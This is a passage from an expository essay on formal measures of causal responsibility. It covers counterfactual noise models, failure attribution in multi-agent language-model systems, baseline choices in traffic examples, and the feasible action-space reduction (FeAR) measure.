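3. Choose an action that the agent would not have taken anyway, given the changes so far.
4. Stop, or move to a later time and add another change.
5. After stopping, play out the game with these changes and the original noise, and check whether the result is different.

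Under the group's 2022 definition, a set that changes the result may be a cause together with its contingency. The program skips any larger set that contains it, because the larger set cannot be minimal. It also skips sets that differ only in the alternative chosen for the last action, because they would give the agents the same m/k. Skipping these sets works for the largest-m/k measure, which this method approximates. A program that calculated the 2022 paper's average over all cause-witness pairs would have to find them all, because that average counts them separately.

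The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique common in game-playing programs, to choose which paths to try first. At each branch, it takes the option with the highest sum of its average score so far and a bonus that is larger for rarely tried options. The program considers each agent in turn, and a path scores well if it gives that agent a high m/k. Half of the weight goes to a hint specific to the game, such as how close the changes brought the team to winning. If a set later turns out not to be minimal, the program deletes it and subtracts its score from the branches above.

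Triantafyllou and Radanovic tested the method on team Goofspiel and on the trick-taking games Euchre and Spades. For each game and hand size, they used 50 games that the two agents had failed to win. The method always found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 steps in ten-card Euchre and within 350,000 in ten-card Spades.

Comparing these figures with 10 billion exaggerates the improvement, because an exhaustive search may reach the right answer long before it finishes. It has to finish only to prove that the answer is right, which the faster method doesn't do. A fairer comparison is how many steps each takes to reach the right answer. When both used the new tree, the faster method needed just over a fifth of the steps that exhaustive search needed in one group of games, and at least 30% fewer steps in four others. Exhaustive search also did better with the new tree than with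 an ordinary game tree, so part of the gain comes from the tree itself.

If the noise is unknown, the program draws ten possible contexts that fit the observed game, searches each one and averages the results. In more than 75% of runs, every agent's estimated degree of responsibility was within 0.25 of the correct value. More computing time would not remove the remaining error, because the same observed game can fit contexts in which the agents' degrees differ.

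### What the data cannot settle

Sampling possible contexts also requires a model of how the noise works, and data cannot fully determine which model is right, as with the two coin-toss models of a patient's treatment. Suppose 60% of patients survive on drug A and 80% survive on drug B, and a doctor gives drug A to a patient, who dies. These survival rates don't determine whether drug B would have saved this patient.

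Imagine that each patient has a hidden number U, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Here are two possible models:

| Model | Survives on A if | Survives on B if |
|---|---|---|
| Frailty | U < 0.6 | U < 0.8 |
| Sensitivity | U < 0.6 | U ≥ 0.2 |

In the frailty model, some patients are sicker than others, and B saves everyone A would save. In the sensitivity model, 40% of patients cannot tolerate A and a different 20% cannot tolerate B. Both models produce the observed survival rates.

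The patient died on A, so U is at least 0.6 in either model. In the frailty model, B would have saved the patient if U was below 0.8, which has probability 1/2. In the sensitivity model, B would certainly have saved the patient. The doctor's choice was therefore pivotal with probability 1/2 or 1, depending on the model. A randomised trial could not show which model is correct, because it would only measure the two survival rates again.

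The Gumbel-max model, which Oberst and Sontag introduced for this purpose in 2019, gives the same answer as the frailty model. It assigns a score to each possible result j:

- score of j = log pⱼ + gⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability of result j, and gⱼ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the right. The result with the highest score happens, and over many cases this reproduces the original probabilities exactly. To find what would have happened on drug B, we keep the same random numbers but use B's probabilities. Switching from A to B raises the score for survival and lowers the score for death. Half of the patients who died on A would have survived on B, and everyone who survived on A would still have survived.

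The survival rates do not support choosing the Gumbel-max model over the sensitivity model. If the sensitivity model were true, the Gumbel-max model would give a probability of 1/2 to something certain. The Gumbel-max model relies on the principle that a change can switch the result only to one that has become relatively more likely. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out in their paper on agent-specific effects that this principle does not always determine a unique answer. When it does not, the particular shape of the Gumbel distribution determines the answer.

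In that paper they assume noise monotonicity instead. Under this assumption, the possible values of each variable have an order, and more noise never moves the variable down that order, whatever happened before. The assumption also selects the frailty model. Once the order is fixed, every counterfactual probability follows from the observed ones. But the modeller has to know the order. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that a model of this kind can fit any such decision process under any order, so the modeller cannot learn the right order from the data.

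In a simulation where six agents move up, down or straight ahead through a network, some wrong orders caused large errors. Reversing the correct order caused much smaller errors, as expected, because also counting the noise backwards recovers the original model.

### From pivotal actions to their effects

When the noise is uncertain, one can still estimate how much a different action would have changed the probability of a good result, and how much of that effect passes through other agents. In the example of the AI that recommends treatments to a clinician, Triantafyllou and colleagues isolate the part that passes through the clinician by comparing three versions of events:

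- Alternative history: the AI makes the other recommendation, and both respond naturally afterwards.
- Actual history: the AI makes its original recommendation.
- Mixed history: the AI makes its original recommendation and repeats its later actions from the actual history, but the clinician acts as in the alternative history.

The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the mixed history and the actual one. Older methods, known as path-specific effects, compare only two histories and can attribute an effect to a clinician who never overrides the AI.

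In a simulation of sepsis treatment, Triantafyllou and colleagues varied how much the clinician trusted the AI. They selected failed treatments in which a different action would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. Even at a fairly high level of trust, the clinician-specific effect was above 0.75 for nearly 40% of the AI's actions. Many of these patients would have been saved largely because the clinician would have acted differently.

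The effects that pass through each agent separately need not add up to the effect that passes through all of them. In a later paper on effect decomposition, Triantafyllou and colleagues found gaps of up to 95% in the sepsis simulation, so they use the Shapley value to divide the combined effect among the agents. They divide the effect that passes through the patient's condition among the steps, according to how much of the uncertainty would disappear if the chance events at each step were known. In the example where the clinician could have overridden the AI at step 10, almost all of that uncertainty concerned the patient's condition at step 13.

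They suggest using these parts to adjust blame. A clinician might be expected to foresee how a treatment affects the patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI will respond to it. Leaving out the part of the effect that passes through the AI reduces the clinician's blame in this example to 73.5% of the full amount.

Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that real cases often violate the causal assumptions behind such figures, and suggest calculating a range of possible values instead. For the patient who died on drug A, the probability that drug B would have helped lies between 1/2 and 1.

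### Failures in teams of language models

Developers face the same problem with teams of language-model agents, which may divide up a task, search the web, write code and message one another. When a task fails, the developer has to find which step to fix in a long record. In Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, the step to find is the "decisive error". *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the definition formally. An action is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one, keeping all earlier steps the same and letting the team continue from there, makes the task succeed. In the benchmark, the earliest decisive error counts as the cause of the failure.

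The decisive-error test checks whether a single action was pivotal, and it has the same problem with overdetermination as the but-for test. Suppose two agents each make a mistake that would have ruined the task on its own, and neither would have acted differently if the other had been right. Correcting only one mistake does not save the task, so neither mistake is a decisive error, although each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The test also depends on which corrections count as feasible. If writing down the right answer counted as a feasible correction for the first agent, the first step of every failed run would be decisive.

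In the first tests on Who&When, the best method for naming the responsible agent was right about 54% of the time, but the best method for naming the step was right only about 14% of the time. Later methods name the step more accurately. *AgenTracer* trains a small language model on failures labelled by replaying runs with changes and by inserting faults. Jin and colleagues feed the record to a language model and use its internal activations at each step, rather than asking it for an answer. They train a smaller network to recognise the activations that go with known causes of failure.

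| Method | Who&When, teams built by an algorithm | Who&When, teams built by hand | Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 16.4% | 5.8% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, judging step by step | 32.0% | 19.0% | 63.6% |
| *AgenTracer* | 37.3% | 20.7% | – |
| Jin and colleagues | 45.4% | 33.3% | 91.4% |

The table shows how often each method identifies the right step. Scores are much higher on *Who&When Pro*, a newer benchmark of 12,326 failures. Its developers replay a successful run exactly up to some point and then insert an error, so they know which step caused the failure. However, inserted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones, and Jin and colleagues trained their network on other failures from the same benchmark.

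Low scores on the original benchmark may also reflect its labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that a failure often has several plausible causes, and that language models seem to do badly largely because benchmarks accept only one answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the step people mark as decisive often comes after the mistaken belief first entered a plan or a list of facts. In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Acting on that evidence might have saved the task, but a single label for the original error doesn't record this missed opportunity.

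### Rerunning the task

A developer can change a step and run the task again instead of asking a model to guess. *DoVer* (2025) describes a system that tests each suspected cause by changing an instruction and resuming the run. According to *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), this system accepts a change if the task succeeds in two of three replays.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) has the same language model choose again at a given step, continues the run many times, and compares how often the runs fail. Choosing again at an early step also gives the agent another chance at every later step, so an unimportant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference. The target in Who&When is the earliest decisive error, so the two methods can give different steps for the same run.

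Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each has a 30% chance of going wrong when the agent chooses again. Choosing again at the later step lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. Going back to the earlier step gives the agent another chance at both, so the probability falls to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Adding the two effects would count part of the improvement twice. The Shapley value gives each step half of 0.91, or 0.455. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 in a test on an artificial model of this kind. Shah has validated the method only on artificial models with known answers.

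Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, applied reruns to real programming tasks, although with single agents instead of teams. They restarted failed runs from many intermediate steps to estimate the probability of success at each point. A step's share of responsibility is:

- (probability of success before the step − probability after it) / probability at the start

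The shares in a failed run add up to 1, and a step that raises the probability of success has a negative share. Estimating the shares in 47 failed runs took about 331 continuations per run. Shen and colleagues also asked four OpenAI models to read each record and name the first mistake. The models named the step with the largest estimated drop in the probability of success in only 7 of 188 answers. The researchers measured this probability just before and after 95 steps that the models had named, and found no drop at 64 of them.

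Judging the models by their 7 correct answers is not entirely fair, because the largest drop is hard to locate even with reruns. In simulations based on the measured runs, the full procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time. In 30 of the 47 failures, no single step accounted for even half of the lost probability. The measurements were still useful for deciding when to restart. Shen and colleagues calculated that, for the affected tasks, restarting when a fresh attempt was clearly more likely to succeed would raise the success rate from 44% to 57%, whereas restarting at the steps the models named would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points.

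Like Bartling and Fischbacher's measure, this one compares each action with what the agent usually does, so Engl's objection applies to it too. If an agent always makes the same mistake, making it again does not lower the probability of success. The agent failed 28 of the 150 tasks on all eight attempts, and Shen and colleagues treat such tasks as having no decisive step, even though the agent might have succeeded with a better decision at one step.

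Reruns also depend on restoring the original situation accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a simulated environment at 24 points and restored each one five times. The five copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies did not include the program's position in its random number sequence. When they restored this too, all the differences disappeared.

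In causal-model terms, the copies had the right state but the wrong noise. Developers often cannot restore the noise in a language model that runs on another company's servers, so they have to repeat the run and average the results. The average estimates how often a different action would succeed with new noise, not whether it would have succeeded in the original run. The equivalent for the two drugs would be giving drug B to new patients, 80% of whom would survive. For the patient who died on drug A, the probability that drug B would have saved them is 1/2 in the frailty model and 1 in the sensitivity model.

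## When an agent cannot abstain from acting

Replaying a failed run requires choosing something for the agent to do instead. In the poisoning stories the replacement seems obvious, because the assassin could have left the glass alone. A driver in traffic has no such neutral option, since a car stopped in a busy lane can also cause a crash.

In *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) use this to object to measures based on pivotality. They argue that such measures suit fairly abstract cases, in which an agent can choose not to act at a given moment. In traffic, everyone is physically present, and "not moving or not stopping would also have an impact". In one of their examples, an automated car brakes abruptly for a child, and the car behind may then run into it. If the automated car had not braked, it would have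 hit the child, so not braking would hardly count as abstaining.

Some models do let agents abstain. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) assumes that every agent has an action called Skip, which changes nothing. In its example, two vehicles at a junction collide if both move at once, and either can prevent the collision by skipping. This is realistic for a vehicle waiting at the line, but one approaching at speed would have to brake to stay out of the junction, which could cause a different crash.

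### What the formulas require

Taken literally, the objection does not apply to the formulas, because they do not require the alternative action to be Skip. Chockler and Halpern, like Engl, require only that some alternative would change the outcome, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider every alternative. Even Parker and colleagues count an agent as "passively" responsible if any of its options would have avoided the outcome, given what everyone else did.

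This was easy to miss in the early examples because most of their variables had only two values. George and colleagues describe the test as whether the outcome would have happened if the agent had not chosen the action. Suzy either throws or doesn't, so she has one alternative, but a car travelling at 50 km/h could have been travelling at any other speed from 0 to 150 km/h. The formulas do give an answer in traffic, but it depends on which of these speeds count as alternatives.

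In *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues still assume that everyone must act at every moment. But they now emphasize the computational cost of the general measures, which limits those measures to simple cases with few actions and states.

### Two cars in line

Suppose one car is driving behind another. Each driver chooses a speed of 0, 1 or 2, and the cars collide if the rear car is faster. The front driver chooses 1 and the rear driver chooses 2, so the cars collide.

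If any alternative counts, both drivers were pivotal, because the front driver could have chosen 2 and the rear driver could have chosen 1 or 0. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1, and Engl's ex post measure gives the same result.

Suppose we compare each driver's action only with a baseline action. If the baseline is 0 for both, the front driver was not pivotal, because the rear car would also have hit a stationary car. The rear driver was pivotal, because the rear car would not have hit anything if it had been stationary. If the baseline is 2 for both, the front driver was pivotal, because choosing 2 would have avoided the collision. The rear driver had already chosen 2 and so was not pivotal.

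Neither baseline is obviously defective. Two cars at the same speed never collide in this model, so neither baseline leads to a collision if both cars follow it. George and colleagues require this of the prescribed action, or "move de rigueur", that serves as the baseline in their measure. The requirement excludes a baseline speed of 0 for the front car and 2 for the rear one, but it gives no reason to prefer 0 for both over 2 for both, or the reverse.

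Three collisions are possible in this model. The table shows who was pivotal for each of them:

| Speeds (front, rear) | Any alternative counts | Baseline 0 | Baseline 1 | Baseline 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | both | rear | rear | front |
| 0, 1 | both | rear | front | front |
| 0, 2 | both | rear | neither | front |

Whatever the drivers did, the rear driver is always the pivotal one if the baseline is 0, and the front driver always is if it is 2. Some researchers do use an extreme baseline. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) takes staying put as the baseline for everyone. In the two-car model, that would mean nobody could ever be pivotal for being hit from behind.

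A baseline of 1 distinguishes the driver who went too fast from the one who went too slowly, which seems right. But if the front driver stopped and the rear driver chose 2, neither is pivotal. If the front driver had chosen 1, the rear car would still have been faster, and if the rear driver had chosen 1, the rear car would still have hit a stationary one. This is another case of overdetermination, and counting changes helps as before. Each driver becomes pivotal if the other keeps to the baseline, so each would have a degree of 1/2.

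### If every alternative counts

We can avoid choosing a baseline by counting every alternative, as the formulas do. In the two-car model, this makes both drivers fully responsible for every collision, because the front driver could always have chosen 2 and the rear driver could always have stopped.

More realistic models make this problem worse, because adding an option can make an agent pivotal but can never stop an agent from being pivotal. Suppose a third driver in the next lane could have swerved between the two cars. That would have prevented this collision, though it would probably have caused another, so the third driver counts as fully responsible under the measure for a crash in a different lane. Adding options does not make the measure more accurate if some of them are absurd.

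The difference between acts and omissions also disappears. A front driver who has been going at 1 all along and one who has just braked from 2 to 1 have the same value in the model, so they are equally responsible. Many people would find that odd, though the distinction is hard to draw anyway. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, imagine an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath. It is unclear whether she did something or merely refrained from breathing.

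### When no choice is safe

A person who can abstain can usually avoid being responsible for what others do, but a driver may not be able to. If the line has a third car, and the front car has stopped while the rear car is going at speed 2, there will be a collision whatever speed the middle driver chooses.

| Middle driver's speed | What happens | Pivotal for there being a collision | Middle driver's degree of responsibility |
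|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rear car hits middle car | rear driver | 1/2 |
| 1 | Both collisions | nobody | 1/2 |
| 2 | Middle car hits front car | front driver | 1/2 |

The middle driver is never pivotal for whether a collision occurs, but one change by somebody else is always enough to make the middle driver pivotal. At speed 0, for example, the middle driver could have prevented the crash by choosing 2 if the front driver had also chosen 2. The middle driver's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/2 at every speed. Under the but-for test, the middle driver is not a cause of the collision, and when the middle driver chooses 1, neither is anyone else.

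Hiller and Heitzig (2021), in *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation*, argue that in some cases we must accept either that an agent cannot avoid responsibility or that something bad can happen for which nobody is responsible. In their example, humanity must decide whether to warm the planet with greenhouse gases. Nobody knows whether an ice age is coming or can say how likely it is. Warming prevents a disaster if an ice age is coming and causes a disaster if it is not.

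They compare two measures. Both begin with the risk that an action involves:

1. For each scenario, find the lowest probability of disaster that the agent could still achieve after the action, and subtract the lowest that the agent could have achieved before it.
2. The risk of the action is the largest of these differences across all scenarios.
3. The strict measure adds up the risks of all the agent's choices. The lenient one first subtracts, at each choice, the risk of the safest available action.

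Warming and not warming each have a risk of 1, because warming leads to disaster if there is no ice age and not warming leads to disaster if there is one. The strict measure therefore makes humanity fully responsible whatever it does, even if all goes well. The lenient measure gives a responsibility of 1 − 1 = 0 in every case, even if disaster follows.

Hiller and Heitzig say only that they cannot see how any reasonable measure could escape this choice, but for their example it is easy to prove. Humanity is the only agent, so if somebody must be responsible for every disaster, it is humanity. Either action may lead to disaster, so humanity cannot be sure of avoiding responsibility. With hindsight, humanity was pivotal for whichever of the two possible disasters happened, so a measure based on pivotality is also strict here. It is less harsh than their strict measure because it assigns humanity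 no responsibility for a disaster that did not happen.

Engl's ex ante measure makes the choice easier still if one is willing to assign a probability to the ice age. If it is 10%, warming has an ex ante responsibility for disaster of 0.9 and not warming has 0.1. Humanity can't reduce its responsibility to zero, but it can choose the option with less. Hiller and Heitzig reject this approach where the probabilities are unknown. They also refuse to assign probabilities to what other people will do, because a member of a firing squad could then escape responsibility by expecting the others to shoot.

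Other papers state the two demands as axioms. *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) requires every group to have a strategy guaranteed to avoid responsibility, and requires some group to be responsible for every undesired outcome. The second axiom applies only where nothing is left to chance or to unknown facts about nature, so the ice-age example does not violate it. *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (2021) adds an axiom that some *individual* must be responsible, and proves that certain combinations of such axioms cannot be satisfied. In the three-car example, a group can be responsible even though no individual is, because when all three cars collide, no driver could have prevented it alone, but any two of them could have.

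*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves a related result for groups of people and AI agents. Its four axioms require that agents are responsible only if they contributed causally, that their responsibility does not exceed what they could foresee, that at least one agent bears more than a negligible share, and that the shares add up to the whole. Above a certain threshold, no allocation satisfies all four. Requiring the shares to cover only a fixed fraction of the whole moves the threshold but does not remove it. The most doubtful axiom is the fourth, that the shares add up to the whole. The paper defends it by citing the legal rule that each defendant is fully liable for a harm that cannot be divided, but that rule fits at least as well with shares that add up to more than the whole.

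The conflict arises only where every option is risky. Hiller and Heitzig also model a choice between cutting carbon emissions and continuing at 2017 levels until 2040. The agents are the European Union and the United States (treated as one agent), China, and the rest of the world, and the undesired outcome is warming of at least 1.5°C. The model ignores emissions before 2018. Cutting is the safer choice whatever the others do, so the strict and lenient measures agree. China and the EU and US have no responsibility if they cut. If they continue, China has a responsibility of 0.66 and the EU and US together have 0.5. Continuing is both the passive option and the harmful one, so comparing each agent with inaction would have given the wrong answer.

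### Ranking the alternatives by normality

One repair is to apply Halpern's normality test, which counts an alternative only if the resulting world is at least as normal as the actual one. Halpern and Hitchcock also use normality to grade causes. A cause's witnesses are the altered worlds that show it made a difference, and a cause ranks higher if its most normal witness is more normal.

This helps explain why people single out one cause when several were pivotal. In an experiment by the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, and none are left when she needs one. Both were pivotal, but only assistants were allowed to take pens. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants' agreement that each had caused the problem averaged 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated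 the experiment with a scale from 1 to 7 and got 4.05 and 2.51. When professors were also allowed to take pens, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although the assistant had done the same thing.

In the two-car example, the ranking works well if the rule applies to each driver separately. Suppose the front driver chose 1, the rear driver chose 2, and the speed limit is 1. Slowing the rear car gives a world in which nobody breaks the limit, while speeding up the front car gives a world in which both drivers break it, so only the rear driver's speed is a cause. If there is instead a minimum speed of 2, as there might be on a motorway, only the front driver's speed is a cause.

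A more natural rule for traffic is to drive no faster than the car ahead. Only the rear driver broke this rule. But slowing the rear car or speeding up the front car would each produce a world in which nobody breaks it. Both worlds are then more normal than what happened, so both drivers count as causes. The ranking applies to whole worlds, so it does not record whose conduct the rule was meant to govern. One could instead compare each driver's action only with what the rule required of that driver, but this amounts to choosing a baseline action.

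Halpern and Hitchcock also mention a default that needs no social rule. In Newton's physics, an undisturbed body continues at the same speed in the same direction. George and colleagues suggest the same thing as a simple baseline for traffic. It restores a distinction between acting and not acting, because only a driver who changes speed departs from it:

- If both cars had been going at 2 and the front driver slowed to 1, the front driver alone was pivotal.
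- If both had been going at 1 and the rear driver sped up to 2, the rear driver alone was.
- If the cars were already going at 1 and 2 and neither driver changed speed, nobody was.

The last result is poor because the rear driver had failed to brake. The first is no better if the front driver slowed down for a child. George and colleagues acknowledge that we expect people to slow down when someone is in front of them, and suggest deriving the baseline from models of social behaviour instead.

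Halpern and Hitchcock use the ranking to represent disagreements, such as whether a neighbour who failed to water some flowers caused their death, and do not claim to know which ranking is right. If omissions are always more normal than actions, the neighbour's failure was not a cause. If watering and not watering are equally normal, it was a cause, and so was every other neighbour's failure. If the answer depends on whether the neighbour had promised to water the flowers, the ranking must take promises into account. Halpern and Hitchcock also note that a rule such as "don't cause problems" is useless here, because one would have to know who caused the problem before knowing who broke the rule.

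### Default outcomes

Formal accounts of harm face a similar choice. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default outcome instead of a default action. Under its definition, an action harms someone only if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than both an alternative outcome and a default level of well-being. The modeller sets this default level based on the context.

A default outcome can be used to separate harming people from failing to benefit them, and so to identify which events need explaining, but it does not settle whose action explains them. If the front driver goes at speed 1 instead of 2, the driver behind gets home later than they might have. This delay is not a harm, because a sensible default would not include having the fastest possible car in front. A collision is worse than any sensible default, but setting the default at "no collision" does not help to choose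 between the drivers, since either could have prevented it.

*Counterfactual harm* (2022) keeps the use of default actions. It objects that an action can cause an outcome below the default level without intuitively being harmful. It also notes that the stricter version of the rival definition takes the greatest harm over all possible default actions and then applies a cut-off. In the case of the two cars, this is the same as letting every alternative count.

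### Reasonable alternatives

The most direct fix is to consider only what the agent could reasonably have done. Braham and van Hees already require a reasonable alternative for moral responsibility. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) builds this idea into its definition of responsibility for bad outcomes by allowing excuses. An agent that would be responsible because of a strategy it did not choose is excused if it had a rational reason to prefer the one it chose.

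This clears the driver who could have swerved in from the next lane of responsibility, along with a front driver who could have avoided the collision only by speeding on ice. The rear driver is still responsible if slowing down was easy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's allowance for cost has a similar effect, but it reduces responsibility by degrees.

Restricting the alternatives in this way can leave nobody responsible. The lenient measure for the ice-age example is a version of this repair, because it excuses any risk the agent could not have avoided. Similarly, if the front driver had to stop for a child and the driver behind could not have stopped in time, neither had a reasonable alternative at the moment of the crash, so neither is responsible. This may be the right verdict, as some crashes are accidents. But a court or an insurer may still want to know whether one of them should have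 been driving more slowly a few seconds earlier.

People do not seem to excuse drivers so readily. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, recruited 250 people online and assigned each of them to one of five stories. In every story, a partly automated car that has driven itself successfully for a long time reaches a situation it can't handle and signals the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to do so, and the car crashes. Depending on the story, the driver had been paying full attention, looking for a podcast, reading the news, or thinking about dinner or a holiday. Participants rated how aware the driver was, how able the driver was to take control, and how responsible the driver, the car and its manufacturer were, on scales from 0 to 100.

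Participants understood that distraction made drivers less aware and less able to take control, but they did not hold drivers less responsible for that reason. In the statistical model, a one-point increase in the driver's rated ability changed the responsibility rating by 0.07 points, which was not a significant effect. Distracted drivers got more of the blame than attentive ones, and it made no significant difference whether they had chosen the distraction or their minds had wandered. The car's responsibility rating was about 65 points lower than the driver's, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points lower. Neither rating rose when the driver was less able to respond.

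Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because research on automation shows that people are bad at supervising a machine for long periods. They did not tell participants about that research, and most participants had little or no experience of such cars. The question also combined causal, moral and legal responsibility, so the ratings only imperfectly test any causal measure.

Participants' reasons suggest that many were thinking of an earlier decision. They wrote that the driver had chosen to use the automation and was supposed to keep watching the road. A measure that compares whole strategies, like Engl's, can count that earlier choice. A driver who could not have reacted in time after the warning was still pivotal for the crash, because the driver could have chosen not to use the automation. Whether the driver had a reasonable alternative therefore depends on how far back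 one looks. The driver may have had none at the moment of the warning, but driving by hand would have been easy an hour earlier.

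## Measuring the moves an agent leaves to others

A driver who cuts in front of another car may not cause a crash, but can still leave the other driver with fewer safe options. George and colleagues use this effect to measure causal responsibility in traffic, and call their measure feasible action-space reduction (FeAR). Because an agent in traffic must always do something, they compare its action with the one a norm prescribes, and count how many safe moves each leaves to another agent.

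### Counting safe moves

The 2023 version uses a grid. In each round, all the agents act at once, and each has 17 possible moves, since it can stay where it is or move one to four cells up, down, left or right. A move is feasible if, given what the others do, it does not lead to a collision with another agent or the edge of the map.

The norm assigns each agent a default action, its move de rigueur. To find the FeAR of agent i towards agent j, one counts j's feasible moves twice:

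- n is the number that j has, given what everyone else actually did.
- n* is the number that j would have had if i had made its move de rigueur and the others had acted as they did.

The measure is the proportion of j's moves that i took away:

- FeAR of i towards j = Z[(n* − n) / (n* + ε)]

Here ε is a tiny positive number that prevents division by zero. The function Z keeps the result between −1 and 1 by replacing anything lower with −1 and anything higher with 1. (In their 2026 paper, George and colleagues misprint Z in a form that would always give −1.)

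A positive value means that i left j fewer safe moves than the move de rigueur would have, which George and colleagues call being assertive. A negative value means that i left j more, which they call being courteous. A value of 0 means that i made no difference to the number. A value of 1 means that i left j no safe moves, although the move de rigueur would have left at least one, so i was pivotal in trapping j if we consider only that alternative. The scale is asymmetric, because halving j's safe moves gives 0.5 while doubling them gives −1.

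An agent that follows its "move de rigueur", the move the norm prescribes for it, always has a responsibility value of 0 towards everyone else. The prescribed moves must therefore not lead to collisions, or everyone could follow the norm and crash, and nobody would count as responsible. George and colleagues also assume that all the agents know the norm, and they want it to fit human habits. If drivers have learned to stop at a junction, for example, the norm should not require them to drive straight through.

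Each agent's value for itself is the number of safe moves it has divided by the number it would have if everyone else followed the norm, with a maximum of 1. This value shows how much freedom the other agents leave it.

### Two agents on a lane

Suppose agent 1 stands two cells from the left end of a lane. Agent 2 is to its right, with one empty cell between them and plenty of room beyond. If agent 2 stays put, agent 1 has four safe moves: it can stay, go one cell right, or go one or two cells left. If agent 2 moves one cell left, agent 1 can no longer go right and has only three.

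If the norm is to stand still, agent 2's value towards agent 1 for moving left is therefore (4 − 3)/4 = 0.25. If the norm is to move one cell right, agent 2 should have left agent 1 five safe moves, and the value is (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4. If the norm is to move two cells right, it is (6 − 3)/6 = 0.5. The same calculation gives the values for the other moves:

| Move | Norm: stand still | Norm: one cell right | Norm: two cells right |
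|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 goes one cell left, towards agent 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Agent 1 goes one cell right, towards agent 2 | 0.17 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Agent 2 goes one cell right, away from agent 1 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Agent 1 goes one cell left, away from agent 2 | −0.17 | −0.4 | −0.75 |

In the second row, agent 1 moves up behind agent 2. The move is assertive if agents should stand still, because it crowds agent 2, but courteous if they should move two cells right, because agent 1 is then hanging back.

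If agent 1 goes right while agent 2 goes left, they collide in the empty cell. George and colleagues write that when there is a collision, FeAR indicates each agent's share of responsibility. But under the norm of moving two cells right, agent 1 has a value of −0.25 and so counts as courteous to the agent it has just hit. (Their paper also swaps the two agents' values for themselves in this collision. Under the norm of standing still, they should be 0.75 for agent 1 and 0.83 for agent 2.)

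### Caught between two others

In another example, agents 1 and 2 approach an intersection from the left, with agent 2 in front, and agent 3 comes from above. The norm is for everyone to stay put. The table shows how far the other two restrict agent 2 in five versions of the story:

| What happens | Agent 1 towards agent 2 | Agent 3 towards agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 approaches slowly, agent 2 stays, agent 3 crosses safely | 0.3 | 0.4 |
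| Agent 1 speeds up and hits agent 2 from behind | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Agent 2 moves one cell forward, and nobody collides | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Agent 2 moves two cells forward and collides with agent 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Agent 2 moves two cells forward, but agent 3 stays, and nobody collides | 0.4 | 0 |

The middle three rows are identical because FeAR does not depend on which move the affected agent chooses. Agent 2's options are equally restricted whether it hits agent 3, is hit by agent 1 or moves safely between them. In the fourth row, agent 1 has the highest value although it took no part in the collision. It had made standing still unsafe for agent 2, but agent 2 could still have moved forward by one cell instead of two.

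Agent 1's value also depends on what agent 3 does. It falls from 0.7 to 0.4 when agent 3 stays, even though agent 1 does the same thing. Agent 2 can be courteous to one neighbour and assertive to another with the same move. It makes room for agent 1 but blocks agent 3's path when it moves two cells forward.

High values do not necessarily mean danger. George and colleagues generated 10,000 random arrangements of four agents on a lane, again with standing still as the norm. In the arrangement with the largest values overall, no agents collided. All four were moving along the lane together, so each restricted those in front and made room for those behind.

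### From cells to accelerations

Real vehicles do not move in cells. In their 2025 paper, George and colleagues replace the 17 moves with accelerations of any strength up to a maximum, in any direction. Each agent keeps its acceleration constant for a short period. The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw a chart of the affected agent's possible accelerations, with strength on one axis and direction on the other, and divide it into small rectangles.
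2. For each rectangle, work out the area that the agent could sweep through with those accelerations.
3. Count the rectangle as feasible if this area never overlaps with an obstacle or another agent during the period.
4. Add up the areas of the feasible rectangles and use the total in place of the number of moves.

For example, a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path, and the pedestrian slows down. The robot leaves the pedestrian 30% less feasible area than it would have by continuing at a constant velocity, so the robot's value is 0.3. By slowing down, the pedestrian leaves the robot 10% more, so the pedestrian's value is −0.1.

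Besides constant velocity, George and colleagues use baselines from the social force model, a standard simulation of pedestrians in which people move as if repelled by each other and attracted to their destinations. People in this model can still collide, so one has to check that the resulting norm is consistent.

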